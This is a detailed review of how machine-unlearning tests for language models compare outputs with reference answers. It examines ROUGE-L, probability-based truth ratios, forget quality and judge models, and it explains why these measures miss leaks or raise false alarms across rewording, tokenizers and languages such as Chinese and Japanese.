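# Whether tests of machine unlearning that compare outputs with reference answers hold across languages and output formats

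## How forgetting is measured against a reference answer

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on selected data. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and the data may be a person's biography, a series of novels or the knowledge needed to build a weapon. To test whether unlearning worked, researchers usually ask the changed model questions and compare its output with a reference answer, a correct answer stored in advance. The less the output resembles the reference answer, the more they consider the model to have forgotten.

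Unlearning began as a response to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a similar Californian act let people demand the deletion of their data, and *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) takes as its typical case a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Copyright is another motive. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing knowledge that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. Developers already train models to refuse requests for such knowledge, but users find ways around refusals, and a model without the knowledge could not provide it.

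### The ideal: a model that never saw the data

The training data D is split into a forget set F, which the model should forget, and a retain set R, which is everything else. In question-answering tests, both sets consist of question-answer pairs. The sure way to forget F is to discard the model and train a new one on R alone. This retain-only model is the standard for true forgetting because it shows how a model behaves when it has never been trained on F.

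Developers of large models cannot retrain on only the retained data for every unlearning request. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that researchers often have no access to the training data, and that even with it, a full training run costs too much. Developers therefore adjust the existing model and try to bring it close to the model that retraining would produce.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, formally define "near". Training is partly random, so repeated training on R produces slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned models follow the same probability distribution as the retrained ones, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance. Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite list of prompts does not establish exact unlearning. Practical tests have only such a list. Yoon and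 colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for work that uses retraining as its standard, and would call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. Most of the field uses the word more loosely.

### The standard experiment

Nobody can list everything about a real person that a commercial model was trained on. Maini and colleagues therefore had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, so that a model could learn the facts about them only from the profiles.

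*Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set of 40 invented people with seven attributes each, with questions and answers written in five languages. One of these people is named Melanie Ball. Suppose that her profile lists a master's degree, although the education levels in the original data stop at "university". The question is "What is the education level of Melanie Ball?" and the reference answer is "Melanie Ball holds a master's degree."

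The tester fine-tunes a ready-made language model, or continues its training, on all the profiles until it gives the written answer to nearly every question. In TOFU this raised the average overlap between the outputs of Meta's Llama-2-7B and the reference answers from 0.36 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before fine-tuning, the model had not been trained on these authors' profiles, yet its outputs contained over a third of the wording of the reference answers, presumably because the questions supply the names and the answers use stock phrases.

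The tester also fine-tunes a fresh copy of the ready-made model on the retain set only, so this copy is never trained on anything about Melanie Ball. Training this retain-only model is practical here because only the short fine-tuning has to run twice, not the original training.

Then comes the unlearning. In TOFU the forget set holds 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 authors; say that in this case it includes Melanie Ball. Three methods recur throughout the literature:

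- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, changing the model's weights so that the reference answers become less probable.
- Gradient difference does the same while continuing ordinary training on the retain set, to protect what the model should keep.
- Negative preference optimization, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, introduced, treats each reference answer as a rejected response and lowers its probability relative to the original model, with a push that fades once the answer has become improbable.

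The fading matters because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent improves forgetting briefly, then damages the model so badly that it starts to produce gibberish.

Finally, the tester asks about Melanie Ball's education again and scores the output. The tester also scores answers to questions from the retain set in the same way, but for these a high score is good. Without the retain questions, a model so damaged that it produced only gibberish would seem to have unlearned perfectly, since gibberish has nothing in common with any reference answer.

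### What the main benchmarks compare

A benchmark combines data, questions and scoring so that different methods can be compared on the same test. Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from 2024 on language-model unlearning and found that 82% relied on forget and retain questions. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, accounted for 31% of the papers.

TOFU makes two kinds of comparison. The first uses ROUGE-L, a score from research on automatic summaries, to measure how much wording the model's output shares with the reference answer. The second compares the unlearned model with the retain-only model. For each forget question it computes the truth ratio, which relates the probability of wrong answers to that of a right one, and a statistical test then checks whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution. Only the second comparison measures whether the unlearned model meets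 the ideal, but researchers often omit it. Yoon and colleagues observe that several later papers used TOFU without the retain-only model and judged forgetting by whether the output failed to reproduce the reference answer.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Two of its six criteria use ROUGE-L to measure forgetting. In one, the model continues a passage from its opening, and the tester compares the result with the true continuation. In the other, the model answers a question about the passage, and the tester compares the answer with a reference answer. A third criterion measures whether an outsider could detect that the passages had been in the training data, with the retain-only model as the baseline. The remaining three cover the model's usefulness and how well an unlearning method handles large or repeated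 requests.

The two overlap comparisons in MUSE can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Lee and colleagues applied negative preference optimization, combined with training on the retain set, to a model that had learned the news articles. The model lost the articles' exact wording, and its score for continuing passages dropped to 1.2 out of 100, far below the retain-only model's 20.8. But it kept much of their content, still scoring 54.6 on questions about the same articles, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for the retain-only model.

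*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 famous people, such as Stephen King, whom existing models can already answer questions about. The unlearning method receives the model and the person's name, but no text to forget or retain. RWKU then tests the model with fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions and questions meant to trick it into answering, and scores the answers against reference answers using ROUGE-L. Because RWKU has no retain-only model, its scores can measure how far a model's outputs have moved, but not how close they are to those of a model that never read about the person.

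WMDP differs most from the rest. It consists of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, each with four options. The reference answer is a letter from A to D, and the tester compares it with the letter the model rates highest, so the model never has to put the dangerous knowledge into words. The tester then compares the model's accuracy with chance, which is 25%. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues propose, which alters the model's internal activations, reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%.

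### Three families of scores

The scores in these benchmarks and their successors differ in what a tester needs to compute them.

An overlap score counts the words or characters that the output and the reference answer share. ROUGE-L is the usual choice. Exact match is stricter and gives 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Overlap scores take little compute, anyone can reproduce them, and they work even when the tester can reach the model only through a chat window.

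A probability score requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to text. The tester supplies a question and a fixed answer, such as "Melanie Ball holds a master's degree", and records how probable that answer is under the model, without having the model generate any text. The truth ratio and the WMDP procedure both work this way, and in WMDP the fixed answers are the four answer letters.

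A meaning score needs a second model to compare the meaning of the output with that of the reference answer. One version converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. Another uses a judge model, a language model that judges whether the output conveys the same fact as the reference answer.

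Papers often combine the families of metrics, and how they combine them can matter as much as which ones they choose. *GRACE* (2026) uses ROUGE-L, answer probability and embedding similarity in its measure of the model's usefulness, but its forgetting score is 1 minus the harmonic mean of only ROUGE-L and answer probability. A harmonic mean is zero whenever one of its parts is zero. If the unlearned model's outputs share no words with the reference answers, the forgetting score is therefore a perfect 1, even if the model still assigns the reference answers a high probability.

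Judge models have become more common. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) adopts a protocol that replaces "brittle ROUGE-style matching" with a judge model. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) uses a judge model to rate both the removal of the unwanted knowledge and the quality of what the unlearned model writes instead.

The vocabulary for this shift is misleading, because a metric can use a reference answer and still judge meaning. Hwang and colleagues contrast "reference-based" with "semantic-based" metrics and call for reference-free evaluation in their conclusion, but their own judge model checks whether the output contains "required content" taken from the reference answer. Embedding similarity also needs a reference answer, as do most judge models in unlearning tests. The families of metrics differ in whether they match the reference answer's words, measure its probability,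 or look for the fact it states. A mistake in the reference answer makes all three less reliable.

### Validity and the two kinds of error

A score is valid here if it tracks whether someone can still get the fact from the model. For example, it should be high as long as the model can be made to reveal Melanie Ball's degree, in any wording or language, and low once it can't.

For a single output there are two ways to go wrong. A missed leak is an output that reveals the fact although the score counts it as forgotten; Hwang and colleagues and others call this a false negative. A false alarm is an output that does not reveal the fact although the score counts it as remembered. Both are easy to produce by hand with a simple count of shared words:

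| Output after unlearning | Reveals the degree? | Words of the reference answer found in it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Ball holds a master's degree. | yes | 6 of 6 | correct: remembered |
| She went on to an MSc. | yes | 0 of 6 | missed leak |
| Melanie Ball holds a bachelor's degree. | no | 5 of 6 | false alarm |
| I do not know. | no | 0 of 6 | correct: forgotten |

Comparing outputs with an English reference answer would also miss a leak if the model named the degree in Chinese. Hwang and colleagues saw a model reply in Chinese to English questions after unlearning.

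The table assumes a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 5 shared words. Most papers set no cut-off and instead report an average over all questions, which hides the individual errors. Missed leaks lower the average and false alarms raise it, so it can look plausible even when both occur.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested how often such errors change the verdict on a whole model, using a property they call faithfulness, which is close to validity. They trained 30 models on texts that contained the TOFU facts in various forms and 30 on similar texts without them, then checked whether a score ranks the informed models above the uninformed ones. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly picked informed model scores higher than a randomly picked uninformed one; guessing would give 0.5. ROUGE reached 0.79, so about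 one pair in five came out in the wrong order. False alarms may be one reason, since an output can match the parts of a reference answer that have nothing to do with the fact. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar check on models that handle images as well as text and found an AUC of 0.87 for ROUGE-L and 0.92 for answer probability.

These figures are fairly good, which makes it hard to dismiss overlap and probability scores outright. But they come from pools of models that had or had not learned certain facts, and none of the models had gone through unlearning. Unlearning can change how a model expresses a fact without removing the fact, so a score that ranks these pools well may still fail on a model that now tends to answer in Chinese.

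Low forget-set scores can also mislead because the target is the retain-only model's score, not zero. In MUSE, the retain-only models, which had never seen the forget set, scored 33.1 on the news questions and 28.9 on the Harry Potter questions. Plain gradient ascent and plain negative preference optimization scored 0 on both, which could be mistaken for better forgetting, but they also scored 0 on the retain set. Yoon and colleagues note that a blanket refusal likewise brings ROUGE towards zero while moving the model away from the retain-only one.

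Meaning scores need the same comparison because a model can guess correctly. In Hwang and colleagues' data, education has three possible values and gender has two. A model that knows nothing about Melanie Ball but picks evenly among the three education levels will be right a third of the time, and even a perfect judge model will mark those answers as revealing the fact. A lucky guess can't be told from a memory by inspecting a single answer, but comparison with a retain-only model over many questions can separate the two, because it shows how often guessing succeeds.

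Even flawless scoring covers only the questions the tester asked. In the table, "I do not know" is correctly scored as "forgotten", but the same model might reveal the degree when asked in German. Each combination of question and answer language is a separate way to retrieve the fact, and an English test with English reference answers checks only one.

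## Overlap scores when the answer is reworded

An overlap score measures shared wording, so it detects a fact only when the model states it in roughly the words of the reference answer. This causes errors even when the question, the output and the reference answer are all in English.

### Exact match and ROUGE-L

Exact match requires the output to be identical to the reference answer. It almost never gives a false positive, because an output identical to a correct answer reveals the fact. But it misses many leaks, because one added or changed word reduces the score to 0. It suits one-word answers and multiple-choice letters better than full sentences.

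ROUGE-L gives partial credit based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words stand between them. A program finds its length by filling in a table with a row for each word of the reference answer and a column for each word of the output. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence up to that pair of words. If the two words match, the cell's value is one more than the value diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise, it is the larger of the values directly above and directly to the left. The last cell holds L, the length for the full texts.

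If the reference answer has m words and the output has n, three scores follow from L:

- recall = L / m
- precision = L / n
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n)

TensorFlow's *TF.Text Metrics* defines ROUGE-L as a weighted harmonic mean of recall, the share of the reference answer that the common subsequence covers, and precision, the share of the output that it covers. With equal weights, this is F1. TOFU uses only recall, according to *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025).

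The reference answer "Melanie Ball holds a master's degree" has six words if "master's" counts as one. Exact match gives 0 to all four of these outputs:

| Output | Reveals the degree? | L | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Ball holds a doctoral degree. | no | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| She completed graduate study at master's level. | yes | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| A master's. | yes | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
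| Records show that Melanie Ball holds a master's degree, though this could be out of date. | yes | 6 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

No cut-off on any of the three scores separates the false answer from the true ones. Under F1, the false answer even scores highest.

Extra words lower F1 but not recall, so recall is better suited to wordy answers. But a model could get full recall by listing every option. "Melanie Ball holds a bachelor's, a master's or a doctoral degree" contains all six words of the reference answer in the right order without revealing which degree she holds.

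### Templates and rewording

Usually only a few words of a reference answer, say k of m, state the fact, and the rest form a template. A model that copies the template but gets the fact wrong has a recall of (m − k)/m. A model that gets the fact right but rewords the template has a recall of about k/m. The false answer therefore scores higher whenever the fact takes up less than half of the reference answer, and the gap widens as the template gets longer.

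Fine-tuning makes models likely to copy templates. The retain-only model learns the answer style from the retain set and can use it to state invented facts about people it has never read about. An unlearned model may also keep the style after losing the facts.

*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2025) gives examples of this from TOFU. The paper proposes Model State Arithmetic, an unlearning method that fine-tunes an earlier saved version of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the final model. In the forget-set example, both the unlearned model and the retain-only model keep the format of the reference answer but get the key fact wrong. Their ROUGE-L scores are still high enough to suggest that forgetting failed. The retain-set examples show the opposite error: the models answer correctly in different words, and their low ROUGE-L scores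 suggest that they have lost the knowledge. On the forget set, the same kind of rewording can hide knowledge that the model still has.

The same study measured both kinds of score on OLMo-2-7B, an openly available model, after removing 20 of TOFU's 200 authors. The judge model, GPT-4o, chose which text was factually closest to each output: the reference answer, the retain-only model's output, one of several deliberately wrong answers, or none of these. An output counted as forgotten if GPT-4o did not choose the reference answer.

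| Model | ROUGE-L on the forget set | Share counted as forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Retain-only | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Model State Arithmetic | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.92 |

UNDIAL, which trains a model on an altered version of its own predictions, scores within 0.02 of the retain-only model on ROUGE-L. By that measure, it has forgotten almost exactly as much as it should. But for about half of the questions, GPT-4o judged UNDIAL's output the closest to the reference answer. RMU, the activation-altering method from WMDP, scores far lower on ROUGE-L than the retain-only model because it often refuses to answer.

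The retain-only model's score of 0.99 is high partly because its own output was among the texts GPT-4o could choose. This does not affect the comparison between unlearning methods. Negative preference optimization and Model State Arithmetic have the same ROUGE-L score, but the share of outputs the judge model classified as forgotten was 13 percentage points higher for Model State Arithmetic.

Overlap scores also depend on word order. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) scored three answers against the reference "The capital of France is Paris". The false answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scored 0.83, while the true answers "Paris is the capital of France" and "Of France, Paris is the capital" scored 0.5 and 0.17.

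Part of this gap comes from the scoring software, a package that RWKU also uses. The scores are consistent with counting "The" and "the" as different words and leaving the comma attached to "France". A program that ignored capitals and punctuation would give the two true answers 0.67 and 0.5, still below the false answer.

A benchmark can reduce the influence of templates by using shorter reference answers. Singh and colleagues built a data set called Less Prominent Facts, with 100 forget questions about five historical topics and answers of one or a few words. For example, the reference answer for the first person executed in the Salem witch trials is "Bridget Bishop", and any sentence that names her has full recall. But recall can still be misleading when answers are short. One question asks after how many seconds of flight the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, and the reference answer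 is "73s". The output "73 seconds" shares no word with it. Against the reference answer "Battle of Talas", the wrong answer "Battle of Tours" would have a recall of 0.67.

### How programs split text into words

Before a program can count shared words, it has to split each text into tokens, and this tokenization affects the scores even in English. By default, TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* replaces everything except letters and digits with spaces and then splits the text at the spaces. "Master's" becomes "master" and "s", so the reference answer about Melanie Ball has seven tokens. The recall of the false doctoral answer drops from 0.83 to 0.71, and that of the true answer about graduate study rises from 0.17 to 0.29. If the false answer were "Melanie Ball holds a bachelor's degree", the "s" would count as a match and recall would be 0.86.

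ROUGE scores from different programs are hard to compare. Google Research offers a package that reproduces the original ROUGE program, but according to its description, PyPI's *ROUGE score*, some other Python implementations of ROUGE give different results. The package can also reduce words to their stems, so that "degrees" matches "degree", but this doesn't help with synonyms.

In non-Latin scripts, the default settings can make the ROUGE score meaningless. Hugging Face, whose software many AI researchers use, relies on Google's ROUGE package and its default tokenizer, according to a reply in the forum thread *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*. Another thread, *ROUGE score problem*, traces all-zero results to this tokenizer, which keeps only the letters a to z and digits. The PyPI page for *紅 (kurenai)*, a package written to fix the problem, shows that the Japanese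 words for "dog" and "cat" score 0 when compared with an identical copy of themselves.

In an unlearning test, a tokenizer that discards Japanese text would give a word-for-word leak in Japanese a score of 0, which would look like perfect forgetting. The retain set would also score 0, which should alert the tester. Testers can guard against this by scoring every reference answer against itself before testing any model, since any score below 1 shows that the tokenizer is discarding text.

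Researchers outside unlearning have reported the same problem. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) describes a "Zero-ROUGE phenomenon" in Bengali, and *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns of "zero or near zero scores" for non-Latin scripts when the user doesn't supply a tokenizer. Scores can be above zero because the default tokenizer keeps digits and Latin letters. If a Russian reference answer gives 1986 as a person's year of birth and the output gives 1986 as the year of death, the tokenizer reduces both texts to "1986" and they match perfectly.

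Programs that split text only at spaces can treat a whole Chinese sentence as a single token, because Chinese doesn't need spaces between words. ROUGE-L then works like exact match, and one changed character reduces the score to 0. *M2QA* (2024) reports this fault in the standard scoring program for SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark. It split the Chinese text with a word segmenter instead, which changed the measured performance substantially. The PyPI package *multilingual rouge* does something similar for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese, and removes only punctuation from text in other languages.

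A suitable tokenizer stops the false zeros, but it doesn't make ROUGE-L sensitive to meaning. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) compared automatic scores for summaries with human ratings in several languages. In languages such as Hebrew and Arabic, where one word can combine several grammatical elements, a better tokenizer raised ROUGE-L's correlation with the ratings from −0.23 to 0.08, which is still almost no correlation. Summaries vary more in wording than short factual answers do, so the correlation may be higher for those answers.

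### Comparison with human judgements

Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human judgments on 360 outputs. Models unlearned with several methods produced these outputs in response to questions from the forget set of Less Prominent Facts. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash first judged whether each output gave the correct answer. Six people then saw the question, the reference answer, the output and Gemini's verdict, and said whether the verdict was right.

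The results form a ROC curve, the kind of curve used to calculate the AUC figures in *OpenUnlearning*. For each cut-off, it shows the shares of correct and wrong answers that score above it. With a good metric, some cut-off has nearly all of the correct answers above it and few of the wrong ones. Singh and colleagues found ROUGE-L "poorly aligned with human perception" and the judge model almost perfectly aligned with it.

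The six people agreed unanimously on 96.7% of the outputs, and pairs of them agreed on 97.8% on average. These figures measure agreement among the people, not the judge model's accuracy. Seeing the judge model's verdict first may also have biased people towards it, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. This bias is less likely to explain ROUGE-L's poor result, because the answers are mostly dates, names and places that are easy to check against the reference answer.

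*OpenUnlearning* reported a fairly good AUC of 0.79 for ROUGE, but that was for ranking whole models. Here ROUGE-L was used to sort single answers, so the effect of a template or an unusual phrasing was not averaged out over many answers.

Singh and colleagues also report that the ranking of unlearning methods on RWKU changes when they replace ROUGE with their own measure. Their comparison covers six methods. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, two methods that had tied for third place separated. On the ordinary questions, gradient difference and the new method, JensUn, swapped first and second place. However, the new measure differs in two ways: a judge model replaces ROUGE, and a fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every one of several rephrased questions. For four of the methods, the judge model's results on the original RWKU questions make it possible to separate the two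 changes. All figures are percentages for the ordinary questions, and lower means more forgetting:

| Method | ROUGE | Judge model, original questions | Judge model, all rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| Direct preference optimization | 19.6 | 28.2 | 42.0 |
| Negative preference optimization | 22.3 | 24.4 | 50.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 40.5 | 68.7 |

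Gradient difference lost first place because of the rephrased questions. On the original questions, the judge model marked none of its answers correct, so no other method could have beaten it there. Changing the scorer reversed the order of negative preference optimization and direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the reference answer. The rephrased questions then reversed their order again.

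The judge model's scores for the original questions are mostly a few points higher than ROUGE's, and the largest difference on the fill-in-the-blank questions was 11 points. This is consistent with ROUGE missing some leaked answers, though ROUGE's score is an average overlap and the judge's is a percentage of correct answers, so the two aren't directly comparable. In this comparison, rephrasing the questions changed the results more than replacing ROUGE did.

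### Why averages can agree when single answers don't

The best evidence for overlap scores comes from Jeung and colleagues, who study whether a model can withhold one fact while answering another question in the same prompt. They compared ROUGE with a judge model that rates outputs from 0 to 10. The two scores had a correlation of 0.984 for usefulness on the retain set, 0.971 for forgetting and 0.983 for prompts that mix both kinds of question. These correlations support ROUGE as much as the judge model, though Jeung and colleagues present them as support for the judge model.

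Such agreement is possible even if ROUGE misjudges many individual answers. Suppose outputs that reveal the fact have an average ROUGE score of 0.6, and all other outputs average 0.3. A model that reveals a share p of the facts then has an average score of 0.3 + 0.3p. If several models differ only in p, their average scores rise linearly with p, and the correlation with a perfect judge is 1. This holds even if some leaks score 0.15 and some false answers score 0.83, because these errors cancel out over many questions.

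This works only if the models share a style. Suppose one model refuses to answer whenever it does not reveal the fact, and those refusals score 0 instead of 0.3. If it still reveals a fifth of the facts, its average is 0.12. A model that retains none of the facts but answers in the usual template averages 0.30, so ROUGE would rank the first model as having forgotten more.

The detailed TOFU results in *SEPS* fit this explanation. They cover twelve unlearning methods, each tested with forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. Across the methods, the correlation between ROUGE scores and the judge model's scores on the forget set is about 0.98 for the 1% set and 0.91 for the 10% set, but only 0.15 for the 5% set.

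Even the 0.98 correlation is of little use for comparing similar methods. In the 1% test, four methods score between 0.41 and 0.44 on ROUGE and about 0.55 with the judge model, while the other eight score at most 0.12 on ROUGE and 0.07 with the judge. The correlation is high because both scores separate these two groups. Among the eight methods that forgot well, the correlation is about −0.1, so ROUGE doesn't help in choosing the best of them.

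In the 5% test, negative preference optimization with continued training on the retain set scored 0.32 on ROUGE and 0.00 with the judge model, which suggests that ROUGE gave false alarms. The zero may be wrong, since the same method scored 0.16 with the judge model in the 10% test. But leaving this method out raises the correlation only to about 0.46.

The opposite error appears with MP-IDK, a method that Jeung and colleagues designed to make a model answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set, even when a prompt mixes them with questions from the retain set. In the 5% test, its forget-set score was 0.03 with ROUGE and 0.17 with the judge model. The gap was much larger on the retain set, where it scored 0.08 with ROUGE and 0.58 with the judge model. Someone relying on ROUGE would conclude the method had destroyed nearly all the knowledge it was meant to keep.

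Average overlap scores can distinguish methods that make a model forget very little from those that make it forget a great deal, if the models answer in a similar style. They are unreliable for comparing methods with similar effects and for deciding whether a particular person's data can still leak.

### When the wording itself must be forgotten

Overlap scores are suitable when the aim is to make a model forget a text rather than a fact. If a publisher objects that a model reproduces its articles word for word, a judge model that accepts paraphrases would raise false alarms by treating a summary as a copy. The two results for MUSE's news articles, where a model lost the wording but could still answer questions about the content, are then both correct, because they measure different things. With a password or a telephone number, the wording and the fact are the same, so exact match is a sensible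 test.

Rezaei and colleagues ran MUSE's passage-continuation test on the benchmark's books, using OLMo-2-7B trained on 29 books, four of which it was to forget. The ROUGE score was 0.49 before unlearning and 0.17 for a model trained only on the books to be retained. Model State Arithmetic lowered the score to 0.16 and negative preference optimization to 0.15, while SatImp, which changes how much weight each part of the forget set receives, lowered it only to 0.43.

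SatImp also fails on a stricter measure, extraction strength, which is higher when a shorter opening is enough for the model to reproduce the rest of the passage exactly. Extraction strength was 0.43 before unlearning, 0.37 after SatImp and 0.02 for the retain-only model.

The retain-only model's ROUGE score of 0.17 probably comes from words such as "the" and "of", which any two passages of English prose share in the same order. The model unlearned with gradient difference scored 0.01, so its continuations overlapped less with the books than those of the retain-only model, which was never trained on them.

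## Scores based on the probability of the reference answer

A probability score does not penalize a model for paraphrasing, because the tester supplies the answer text. But the score depends on the exact text the tester chooses.

### Normalized probability and the truth ratio

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score a fixed answer, the tester gives the model the question followed by the answer, reads the probability of each answer token given the text before it, and multiplies these probabilities. The product, P(a|q), is the probability that the model would answer question q with exactly a.

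Every extra token makes the product of the token probabilities smaller, so Maini and colleagues normalize for length by taking the geometric mean, P(a|q)^(1/|a|), where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose that "Melanie Ball holds a master's degree" has six tokens, and that "holds" has a probability of 0.8 and the other five 0.9. The product is 0.47 and the normalized probability is 0.88. If unlearning lowers the probability of "master's" to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the product drops to 0.05, but the normalized probability only drops to 0.61. The template words keep the average high, much as they do with ROUGE-L.

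The truth ratio corrects for this by comparing a right answer with wrong ones in the same template. Fine-tuning inflates the probability of the wording used in training, so Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each reference answer and then write five false versions of the paraphrase. In one reference answer, the invented author Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". In the paraphrase, historical fiction is her "primary literary genre", and a false version replaces it with romance.

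truth ratio = average normalized probability of the false answers / normalized probability of the paraphrase

If the paraphrase about Melanie Ball's degree has a normalized probability of 0.60 before unlearning and the false answers average 0.15, the truth ratio is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. If unlearning changes these probabilities to 0.30 and 0.27, the ratio rises to 0.90. A ratio near 1 means that the model gives the right answer and the false ones about the same probability. Dorna and colleagues instead divide the right answer's probability by the sum of the probabilities of the right and false answers. Their version would fall from 0.80 to 0.53 in this example, so a high truth ratio can mean forgetting in one paper and knowledge in another.

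### Forget quality

TOFU's forget quality score compares the unlearned model with the retain-only model. The tester computes the truth ratio of every forget question under both models and draws a curve for each model, showing what share of the questions has a ratio at or below each value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves and turns it into a p-value, which is the forget quality. This is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models' truth ratios.

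For a model that had learned all 200 authors, Maini and colleagues obtained a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the forget set of 20 authors. None of their four unlearning methods produced a p-value above 0.05 on the set of two authors. Some did well on larger sets, but the resulting models were unusable.

The p-value also depends on the number of questions. With two authors, or 40 questions, the gap between the curves has to reach about 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 authors, or 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. A model whose curve lies 0.2 from the retain-only model's would therefore pass with 40 questions but fail with 400. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that forget quality gets worse as the forget set grows and concludes that larger sets are harder to unlearn, but part of this trend may come from the test's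 sensitivity to the number of questions.

Scores called "forget quality" are also not always on the same scale. *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) adds computer-generated portraits of the fictional authors in TOFU and tests 11 unlearning methods on models that handle images and text. It reports a forget quality of 0.85 for the model before any unlearning, and no method scored higher. In TOFU, forget quality is a p-value, which should be close to zero for a model before unlearning, and was. The two sets of figures are therefore not comparable.

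### Extraction strength

Extraction strength, which Rezaei and colleagues measured on books, also works for short answers. If k is the smallest number of answer tokens that the tester must supply after the question before the model completes the rest exactly, then:

extraction strength = 1 − k / |a|

If the model needs "Melanie Ball holds a" before it adds "master's degree", k is 4 and the score is 0.33. If it also needs "master's" and adds only "degree", the score is still 0.17, even though the tester supplied the fact. Exact memorization, a related score, is the share of positions at which the model's most probable next token matches the reference answer when all earlier tokens are supplied.

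None of these scores depends on the answer the model would write on its own. Extraction strength comes closest, but even there the model only continues the reference answer's words. This independence can be an advantage because, as Maini and colleagues point out, a model may start giving wrong answers while the right one stays as probable as before, and a tester who reads only the outputs would mistake this for forgetting.

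### A different wording, a different result

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found the opposite error. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and then used gradient ascent to unlearn two authors. Forget quality, reported as a logarithm with 0 as the best value, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet when asked about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the two authors, the unlearned model still reproduced word for word the reference answer that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

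Computing the truth ratio with the original reference answers instead of the paraphrases lowered forget quality to −31.05. Maini and colleagues had introduced the paraphrases to avoid inflated probabilities, but using them had hidden that the model still retained the wording it was trained on.

A value of −5.03 is still a clear failure at the usual 0.05 threshold, so the verdict was correct even though the improvement was misleading. Cho and colleagues describe the values as base-10 logarithms, but the lowest p-value that the test can return for 40 questions per model is about 2 × 10⁻²³, or −22.7 on that scale. The figure of −31.05 is possible if they used natural logarithms or a larger sample, and the direction of the change is the same either way.

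The problem affects more than one score. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) generated substitute texts for the forget set and computed seven unlearning metrics on both the substitutes and the originals. The two sets of results disagreed across three models, three data sets and two unlearning methods.

### The same fact in Chinese

A translation changes the wording more than any paraphrase does. The formulas for gradient ascent and negative preference optimization don't include translations of the reference answers. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, lowering the probability of the English answer must raise the total probability of other texts, which may include the Chinese answer.

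The following numbers are invented. They describe a model that has unlearned Melanie Ball's profile in English. The question is in English in both rows.

| Language of the scored answers | Right answer | False answers, average | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

A tester who scores only the English answers would conclude that the model has completely forgotten the degree, because it no longer gives the true degree a higher probability than a false one. In Chinese, it still gives the true degree a much higher probability. If the other questions follow the same pattern, forget quality computed in English will also fail to detect the knowledge that remains in Chinese, because it uses only the truth ratios in the first row.

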